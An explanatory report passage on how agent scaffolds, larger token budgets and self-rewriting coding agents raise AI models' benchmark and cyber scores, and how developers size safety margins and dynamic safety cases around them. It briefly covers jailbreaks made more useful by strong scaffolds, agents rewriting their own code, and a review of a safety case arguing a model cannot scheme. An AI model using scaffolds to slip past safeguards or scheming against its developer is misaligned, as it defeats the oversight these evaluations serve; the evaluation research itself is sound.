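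The scaffold still made a sizable difference for newer models. In a later post on benchmarking, Epoch AI reported that switching scaffolds changed scores on the same test by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. These are the largest differences found, so a typical change of scaffold would matter less.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares the best agent available at each date with the best model in a minimal scaffold. The advantage of the better scaffolds on SWE-bench peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and then appeared to shrink. AISI could not tell whether this was because scaffolds had become less useful, scores were nearing the benchmark's maximum, or scaffold builders had not caught up with the newest models.

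The clearest null result comes from METR (2026), which tested in February whether Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI, outperform its own general-purpose scaffolds. It measured each system's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the system can complete about half the time.

For Claude Opus 4.5, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. For GPT-5, it compared Codex with Triframe, which has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before it carries one out. METR then recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code gave a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex gave a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

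Each model had the same token limit with either scaffold, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5 (a token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes). METR suspected that Claude Code needed more, so it raised the limit to 32 million, but the result barely changed.

This is good evidence that a developer's polished product may add little to a decent agent loop. It isn't evidence that scaffolds add little in general, because ReAct and Triframe already let a model use tools and correct its mistakes. People also mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas METR's tasks involve no human. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a task by offering further help to a nonexistent user. METR's researcher doubted only that a version of GPT-5 made for Codex would more than double the time horizon, and a somewhat smaller gain could still matter a great deal to a safety team.

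### The cost of a successful attempt

Two scaffolds with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two recent models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. For each model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, which is hard to distinguish from chance with so few tasks. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

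Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found even larger differences in data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records cost as well as accuracy. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year as AI improves, so changing the scaffold can save as much as two years of progress would.

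The effect depended on the model and the task. On scientific programming tasks, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own work made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, the general-assistant test that Starace also used, a specialized scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Most of these comparisons use one general-purpose scaffold as the baseline, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that a weaker baseline would have made the alternatives look far better. The specialized scaffolds may also be too closely tailored to their own benchmarks to work well on other tasks.

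Cost matters for safety because a cheaper attempt allows more attempts. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time, and a new scaffold leaves that rate unchanged but makes each attempt 100 times cheaper. For the price of one old attempt, an attacker can now make 100. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so the true figure would be lower. But a safety test that records only the success rate per attempt would show no change.

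### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

Software can now search for better scaffolds without a human engineer. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, a terminal and a file editor. Over 80 rounds, their system changed the agent's code but not the model's weights. In each round, it picked an earlier version of the agent, which examined logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system then tested the new version and kept it if it could still edit code.

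The best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench problems, up from 20% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test with problems in several programming languages, the score on the full test rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the improvements were mundane, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and had significant computing costs.

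The researchers also tested other models in the original and final agents. The table compares their results with Brand and Denain's. The problem sets differ somewhat, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| Model | Change of scaffold | Before | After | Gain in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | Ordinary to custom | 62.3% | 70.2% | 7.9 | Brand and Denain |
| GPT-4o | SWE-Agent to Agentless | 23% | 33.2% | 10.2 | Brand and Denain |
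| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Epoch AI's tools to Agentless | 33% | 57.6% | 24.6 | Brand and Denain |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Original agent to self-improved agent | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Original agent to self-improved agent | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| o3-mini | Original agent to self-improved agent | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 | Zhang and colleagues |

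The two rows for Claude 3.7 show how much the baseline matters. The model scored 19.0% in Zhang and colleagues' original agent, which they deliberately kept simple so that improvements would be easy to see. It scored about three times as high in the self-improved agent, but that score of 59.5% is slightly below the 62.3% it reached without any custom scaffold in Brand and Denain's example. A safety team that had tested the model in the simple agent would have greatly underestimated its score in the new one, while a team that had used an ordinary good scaffold would have learned almost nothing from the new agent.

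Similar systems have followed. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists one called SICA, whose score on a random sample of SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. A later system reached 78.3% on a sample of 60 problems, but it ran on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so one can't credit the higher score to better self-improvement alone.

### More tokens for the same scaffold

Letting a model work for longer is perhaps the simplest enhancement, since it requires no new design. The EU's Code of Practice lists it, along with additional tools, as a possible reason to reassess a model.

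In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular tested models on their private cybersecurity tasks with much larger token budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones. The average attempt at the higher limit cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, so almost anyone with access to the model could afford the extra capability. However, AISI could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

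AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, converts such gains into time horizons. It defines the horizon as the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter measure than METR's. For the best models on narrow cyber tasks, the horizon rose about sevenfold, from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. Progress among models of the past year also looked faster at the larger budget, with a trend about 60% steeper.

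Other kinds of tasks responded less consistently. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 in one simple loop. They compared results at each test's usual token budget with results at a larger one:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
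| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work in a terminal) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large averages are uncertain because the gains varied widely and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the starting budgets were already large. When AISI started from 1 million tokens instead, a tenfold increase raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. HealthBench's budget was small, but the models had stopped improving well before they used it up.

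McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit more than one answer, a feature any control loop can add. Counting the best answer instead of the first raised scores by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it wasn't. Even the 9-point figure overstates the gain in practice, because someone has to pick the right answer out of several.

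AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. If so, longer runs should increase the risk from cyberattacks more than the risk from biological weapons, because a model usually needs a laboratory to find out whether its advice on biological weapons works.

### Whether newer models still need scaffolds

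Some features of early scaffolds have become part of the models. Developers now train models to reason step by step, which users had to ask for in 2022. AISI notes that reasoning models keep track of a problem and break it into parts in their own chain of thought, which scaffolds used to do. This would help explain why METR found no benefit from more elaborate agents and why AISI saw the gap on SWE-bench narrow. Epoch AI also found that scaffolds matter most for weaker models.

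However, other results suggest that stronger models can benefit more from scaffolding. Starace predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but this prediction failed. The top Anthropic model in that test gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the self-improved agent helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than the older model the system had designed it for. AISI also found that newer models benefit more from large token budgets.

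These findings are compatible if models stop needing old scaffolding techniques as they become able to use new ones. A model that plans well no longer needs a scaffold to plan for it, but it can make better use of a terminal, a long memory or a week of uninterrupted work. A weaker model would lose track of its task long before the week ended. The benefit of any particular scaffold would then shrink with time, but the benefit of the best available scaffold might not. The evidence for this is still limited, because few studies test several generations of models in the same set of scaffolds.

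### Coding scores as evidence about dangerous abilities

Most of these experiments test models on ordinary programming. Brand and Denain found that an experienced engineer could fix about 90% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified in less than an hour. Nearly half of the bugs come from a single project, and much of the code was probably in the models' training data. A scaffold that helps with small repairs to familiar code may not help with a long cyberattack on an unfamiliar network.

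Passing the tests also doesn't show that a repair is good enough to use. METR (2026) found that the maintainers of these software projects would reject roughly half of the repairs that pass. METR did not take this as a basic limit on the models' ability, because the agents could not revise their work after feedback. A scaffold that let them revise might therefore be more useful in practice than its benchmark score suggests.

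Some of the evidence is directly about dangerous abilities. AISI found that giving models better access to tools through scaffolding consistently improves their results on its cyber evaluations, according to a summary of its trends report by techUK, a British technology trade association. In biology, AISI reports that agents with search and coding tools are increasingly useful for parts of design work, though the models it tested still struggled to complete a design from start to finish. Better scaffolding therefore fairly clearly helps, at least with cyberattacks, but how much it helps is much less certain than the precise coding scores might suggest.

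Weak baselines are a problem for evaluators as well as for researchers promoting a new scaffold. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that in February 2026 the group overhauled its scaffold, test environment and token limits, and that the models it retested did significantly better. It changed all three at once, so the scaffold's contribution is unknown. But if an experienced evaluator's setup had this much room for improvement, a developer's safety tests may well have similar room.

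### A fivefold gain and the compute triggers

Suppose that the model took 10²⁶ operations to train, and that the April control loop has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on a set of hacking exercises, compared with the simpler loop that testers used in January. With the April loop, the model would do as well on those exercises as a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations would with the January loop.

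Neither Anthropic's former 4x trigger nor Google DeepMind's former 6x trigger would respond, because effective compute leaves out scaffolding. If the developer had achieved the same improvement by training a larger model, it would have passed the 4x trigger but not the 6x one. At the 3x a year that Anthropic informally estimated for post-training gains, a fivefold gain is worth

ln 5 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.5 years

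of progress, and it arrives on the day the engineers finish the loop. It is also more than three times the 1.5x that Anthropic's 2023 buffer left in the worst case.

Now suppose the developer trains a new model with 3.9 times the compute, just below the 4x trigger, and runs it in the same loop. It is tempting to multiply and conclude that the new system is

3.9 × 5 = 19.5

times ahead of January's. That would be right only if the loop is worth the same to both models. The larger model may already do some of what the loop provides, in which case the true figure is lower. Or it may use the loop better, as larger models did with step-by-step prompting, and the true figure is higher.

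Multiplying the gains of two enhancements is no safer, because they may correct the same mistakes. If two loops each fix 20 failed tasks, but 15 of those tasks are the same, together they fix 25, not 40. Davidson and colleagues' estimates for Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on scientific text, show how much combined gains can vary. Adding a majority vote among several answers multiplied the estimated gain from fine-tuning by 1.2 on school mathematics, 2.4 on a set of science questions and about 700 on competition mathematics. The researchers found some of these figures implausibly high.

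Even the figure of 5 depends on the test. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points to the hacking score, a fivefold gain corresponds to

15 × log₁₀ 5 ≈ 10.5 points.

The same 10.5 points would count as a gain of only 2.2x, well below either trigger, on a test where tenfold compute adds 30 points, and as a gain of about 126x on a test where it adds 5 points.

A developer also cannot assume that a loop will help as much on another task. Zhang and colleagues tried each of their self-improved agents on the test it had not practiced on. The agent developed on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot. But the Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%, while the agent developed on SWE-bench raised it to 50.0%. Hacking and biology have much less in common than these two programming tests, so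 a developer that wants to know what the April loop adds to each has to test both with the loop running.

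## Safety margins as cover for later gains

A developer can avoid retesting a model with every new scaffold if it allows for later improvement in the first test. It measures what the model can do, adds a margin for later gains, and applies the next threshold's safeguards early if the total reaches that threshold. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each applied stronger safeguards to a system before knowing whether it needed them. Neither company gave expected improvements in scaffolding as its main reason.

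### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. The threshold for these safeguards was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) says the company had not established that Opus 4 reached this threshold, but could not rule it out. Under the policy then in force, that was enough to require the safeguards.

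One important piece of evidence was a planning trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave the plans an average of 25% without Claude, 42% with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. Anthropic divided the scores to get each model's "uplift" and considered it alongside other tests:

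| Test | Anthropic's marks | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in the planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8x; significant added risk from 5x | 2.53x | 1.70x |
| First long virology task | Below 0.5 rules ASL-3 out; above 0.8 rules it in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Second long virology task | Same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts, out of 33 | 27 | 17 | 17 |

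In the planning trial, Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but only just. The limit of 2.8x corresponds to a score of

2.8 × 25% = 70%,

which is 7 points above what the Opus 4 group achieved, and both averages had an uncertainty of 13 points either way. If the control group's true average had been 20%, the same 63% would have meant an uplift of 3.15x. Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3.

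Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. The two decisions imply a rough safety margin for this trial. The margin was too small when the limit was 1.1 times the result (2.8 ÷ 2.53) and large enough when it was 1.6 times the result (2.8 ÷ 1.70). But Anthropic did not state a required ratio, and it also relied on the other tests.

Anthropic tested the models with existing scaffolds, giving them tools and agent harnesses and rewriting its prompts after studying failures. But its published reasons for the decision don't mention future scaffolds, although its policy required it to allow for them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had decided after the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to protect the next one more strongly whether or not the need had been shown. It wanted to have the safeguards ready in time and to get practice in improving them. Anthropic was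 therefore planning for stronger models rather than for better software around this one.

Later scaffolds mattered more for Sonnet 4 because it did not get the stronger safeguards. Both its virology scores were in the middle range where Anthropic's thresholds called for further evaluation, and the planning trial had used an earlier, probably less capable version. Anthropic also had some good reassuring evidence, since Deloitte's experts found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, a much better research tool could have used up Sonnet 4's safety margin without changing the safeguards on Opus 4.

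### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on July 17, 2025, combined a new model related to OpenAI's o3 with a web browser, a terminal and connections to outside applications such as Google Drive. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, which the company defines as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could do this.

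OpenAI's earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High. OpenAI reasoned that several recent improvements could together take a model across the threshold, even if each might look minor by itself. The same reasoning would apply to a series of small scaffold improvements.

The evidence was mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting questions. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored highest of the models tested, but still below the median expert's 42%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found it better than o3 on tasks that depended heavily on gathering and analyzing several sources, and about as good on tasks that didn't. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that relied on literature searches, while o3 averaged 1.5. Tools probably account for part of this difference, but the model was also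 new, so the test can't separate the two effects.

Faults in the product may explain some of the weaker results. During SecureBio's testing, the agent apparently stopped carrying out long chains of searches and code on two sets of questions. It answered them after a single short step of reasoning and scored below o3. Seven other experts found the agent weaker at tasks that required it to act than at answering questions, and OpenAI thought technical glitches and incomplete responses might be the cause. Fixing faults like these could make a system more dangerous without further training, so a developer should expect at least that much improvement after the test.

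OpenAI described its results as a lower bound and wrote that other "forms of scaffolding" could bring out behavior beyond what it and its partners had seen. It did not quantify this possibility, and it gave the improvement it had already observed as its reason for the High classification.

### What changes once the safeguards are on

Suppose a new research tool had come out a month after Opus 4 and raised the score in the planning trial from 63% to 80%. The uplift would have been 3.2x, above the acceptable limit. Because the May decision had already put safeguards in place, this result would have changed little for that threshold. Otherwise, Anthropic would have had to notice the tool, repeat the trial and add safeguards while customers were already using the model. This is the main advantage of acting early, and it applies even to scaffolds the developer never hears about.

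The safeguards protect only against the dangers they address. Anthropic's new filters, which read a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material, at first covered only biological weapons. OpenAI's precaution did nothing about cyberattacks, where ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 and remained below High. OpenAI warned that additional scaffolding could substantially raise the agent's hacking results, so it still depended on a safety margin for cyberattacks.

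Scaffolds can also affect how well the safeguards work. Anthropic was less worried about jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's protections) if they also made the model much less capable. A strong scaffold might make up for some of that lost capability, so a jailbreak that seemed harmless in May could become useful to an attacker. The safeguards must also be running, and Anthropic's bioweapon filters were not always running.

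In its announcement, Anthropic reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 protections if it later found that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. To remove them safely, it would have to retest the model with the scaffolds available by then, because the results from May would no longer be enough.

The distance to the next threshold remains a separate question. After moving a model up to ASL-3, Anthropic had to show that it was still far enough from the thresholds for which ASL-3 would be inadequate. For weapons, the next one was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state program. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was well short of this, but the tests gave only a loose idea of the distance:

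- On creative biology questions, Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.41. The test had no clear pass mark. Anthropic warned that this kind of comparison can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of a threshold.
- On computational biology tasks, the models were clearly below the mark on four out of six. On another, half of the outputs from Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were above the lower of two marks, though some answers may have come from published literature.
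- An outside expert who spent two days with the models found Opus 4 about as capable as a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards.

Anthropic had tried hard to get better results with specialized biology tools, which makes its conclusion more credible. But nobody could say how much those tools would have had to improve for the model to reach the next threshold.

### How METR proposed to size a margin

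In its March 2024 guidelines for elicitation, METR recommends first fixing the obvious problems behind failures in a test, then treating the remaining failures according to how easily someone else could fix them.

Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 hacking exercises, and testers read the records of the other 80. In 15 of them, the scaffold cut off part of the instructions, or the model submitted an unchecked answer with much of its token budget unused. METR calls such failures "spurious", because a small fix would work on nearly any task. The testers fix and rerun these attempts or count them as successes, which can raise the score to 35.

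Another 25 failures are "tradeoffs". For example, the model may have run out of tokens because it checked every step too carefully, and telling it to hurry would help here but cause mistakes elsewhere. Testers can count these as successes too, for a score of 60, or try to fix the problem on separate practice tasks and accept whatever failures remain. The last 40 are "real" failures with no obvious remedy, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical point. Testers try to reduce these on the practice tasks, but don't correct them in the final test.

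The result, between 35 and 60, allows for some later improvements without anyone having to build a better scaffold first, but it can't account for a scaffold that overcomes the real failures. METR therefore asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and believe any safety margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their result, and someone later compares the model's actual performance with the projection. METR described all this as informed guesswork because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method.

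The second step is to add an allowance for time. METR (2024) sets out an example protocol in which a developer adjusts the measured score for, say, several months of further elicitation, and compares the adjusted figure with the threshold. The protocol sorts tasks into levels, each of which takes people about four times as long as the one below. Testers add up the model's average success rates on all the levels to get L and convert it to a time horizon in hours:

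H = 4^L ÷ 60.

In one of METR's examples, the success rates are 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, so L is 3.34 and H is about 1.7 hours. If the developer expects better scaffolds to add half a level before the next test, the adjusted horizon is

4^3.84 ÷ 60 ≈ 3.4 hours.

Going up half a level always doubles the horizon, so a developer could use the same allowance for weak and strong models. This is useful if scaffolds add a similar amount at every level, but METR had not verified that its scale was that smooth.

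To find out how large the allowance should be, METR (2024) ran agents based on GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks. With the same basic scaffold, the original pretrained model succeeded 5% of the time and OpenAI's June 2023 version succeeded 30% of the time. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had the model generate eight possible actions at each step so that a second model could choose the best. These changes raised the success rate to 38%.

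METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. But the last gain of 8 points was not statistically significant. Each success rate had an uncertainty of 6 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from zero to about 16 points if the two results are treated as independent, which is a crude assumption because both agents did the same tasks. A cautious tester would therefore have needed a margin about twice the measured gain.

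The experiment was also a poor guide to dangerous abilities, because few of its tasks tested them and METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service. METR expected that performance could still improve substantially, and later scaffolding experiments confirmed this.

### Dynamic safety cases

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers what testers should do if scaffolds might improve radically after a test. A team of skilled testers can reasonably stand in for a few lone attackers, but not for "the entirety of the ML research community". The post suggests that developers forecast scaffold improvements and, while the model stays secure on their own servers, also rerun evaluations as scaffolds advance.

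Safety engineers have a similar idea, the dynamic safety case, for systems that change while in use. AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. If the safety case is dynamic, its owners keep it up to date throughout the system's life. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits the term to Denney, Pai and Habli, and explains how the safety standard UL 4600 applies the idea to autonomous systems. The standard requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim in the safety case may no longer hold.

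*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adapts this to AI and lists scaffolding updates and new tools among the changes that can make old evidence invalid. It recommends linking each indicator to a claim, setting alert thresholds, and comparing new configurations of a system with earlier ones. The following invented example shows how one indicator could work for the model whose engineers write a new control loop in April:

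1. In January, the developer claims that each successful break-in to a small company's network with this model would cost an attacker at least $300 in computing. It argues that mass attacks would not pay at that price.
2. It chooses an indicator: the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate, measured on a practice network with the cheapest effective scaffold it can find.
3. In 200 January attempts, the model succeeds 5% of the time at $50 an attempt. The indicator is $50 ÷ 0.05 = $1,000.
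4. The developer commits to reopening the safety case if the indicator falls below $600. The distance between $600 and $300 is its safety margin.
5. Testers repeat the measurement every month, and before the company releases any new agent software.
6. With the April loop, an attempt costs $40 and succeeds 10% of the time. The indicator falls to $40 ÷ 0.10 = $400.
7. The claim still holds, but the developer must now run fuller tests, add safeguards, or hold the loop back until it has a new argument.

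Unlike a success rate, this indicator also changes when attempts become cheaper. At about $10,000 for 200 attempts, the January measurement would cost little compared with a full assessment, but it covers only one kind of attack. A dynamic safety case still involves retesting, though much of it can be light and the developer decides in advance which results matter.

For biological weapons, a developer could use a broader estimate of risk as the indicator. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a model in which the developer estimates the risk with an unprotected version of the AI system, subtracts the risk that the safeguards prevent, and compares the result with the risk that exists without the system. A better scaffold would raise the estimate for the unprotected version, and the calculation would show whether the safeguards still made up for the increase.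 But the inputs include how much time novices would be willing to spend on causing harm, which is much harder to measure than the cost of an attempt on a practice network.

Developers have not settled how to use such methods. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls for research on when and how developers should update safety cases after deployment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) covers an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals by deceiving its developer. The paper recommends that reviewers ask how long such a case stays valid and why. It also recommends adding an explanation of which observed behavior would invalidate the case. The reviewers were concerned that developers work to give models some of the abilities that could undermine the argument,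 such as awareness of their own situation, because these abilities make products more useful. The same concern applies to scaffolds, which engineers improve so that models can do more.

### Whether developers can rely on margins

A margin is reliable only if the forecast behind it is accurate, and developers have little confidence in their forecasts. Anthropic abandoned its sixfold buffer for this reason. METR's template for less advanced developers relies on scaling laws for training compute to predict when a model will exceed a threshold. METR hoped to find similar laws for elicitation effort, but in 2024 that was still future work.

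A developer may not need a precise forecast if its safety margin is wide enough, but a wide margin brings in safeguards early, and these can hinder people doing legitimate work. When OpenAI tested its monitor for dangerous biology answers on a deliberately difficult set, about 35% of the answers it flagged were acceptable. The monitor also missed about 16% of the dangerous ones, so OpenAI couldn't simply make it more lenient. Both companies planned exemptions for vetted users, which should reduce the harm to researchers but won't help everyone.

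A developer can also apply safeguards early only if they exist. When Anthropic ruled out that Opus 4 had reached the next weapons threshold, it had not yet published what the safeguards for that level would involve. A wide margin below that threshold could have forced it to withhold the model, whereas a wide margin below ASL-3 only meant using protections it had already prepared. The temptation to accept weak evidence that a model is far below a threshold is therefore strongest at the higher threshold, where a mistake would also do the most harm.

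A different problem with a narrow margin is that it can fail without any visible sign. Outsiders can tell when a developer misses a six-month test, but if a customer's scaffold takes a model past a threshold in month two, the January report won't show it. Indicators and METR's later comparison of projected with actual performance partly address this, but both require someone to keep testing.

The best argument for margins is that the alternative, a full retest after every change, is unrealistic. METR designed its example protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. At $3 million a round, a company that updated its agent every week would spend

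52 × $3 million = $156 million

a year, and would have about four rounds in progress at any time. A large developer might be able to afford the money, but the experts who design and grade these tests are harder to find. Frequent rounds can also crowd out work on better tests, as Anthropic complained in 2024. By May 2025 the company had also found that a model's status takes longer to determine as it nears a threshold, so the tests that matter most are the hardest to repeat. A precaution like the one for Opus 4 gives testers time to finish them. Between such rounds, a developer could run a cheap indicator on each major scaffold and record how much of the margin it uses up, which would also give it better evidence for setting the next one.
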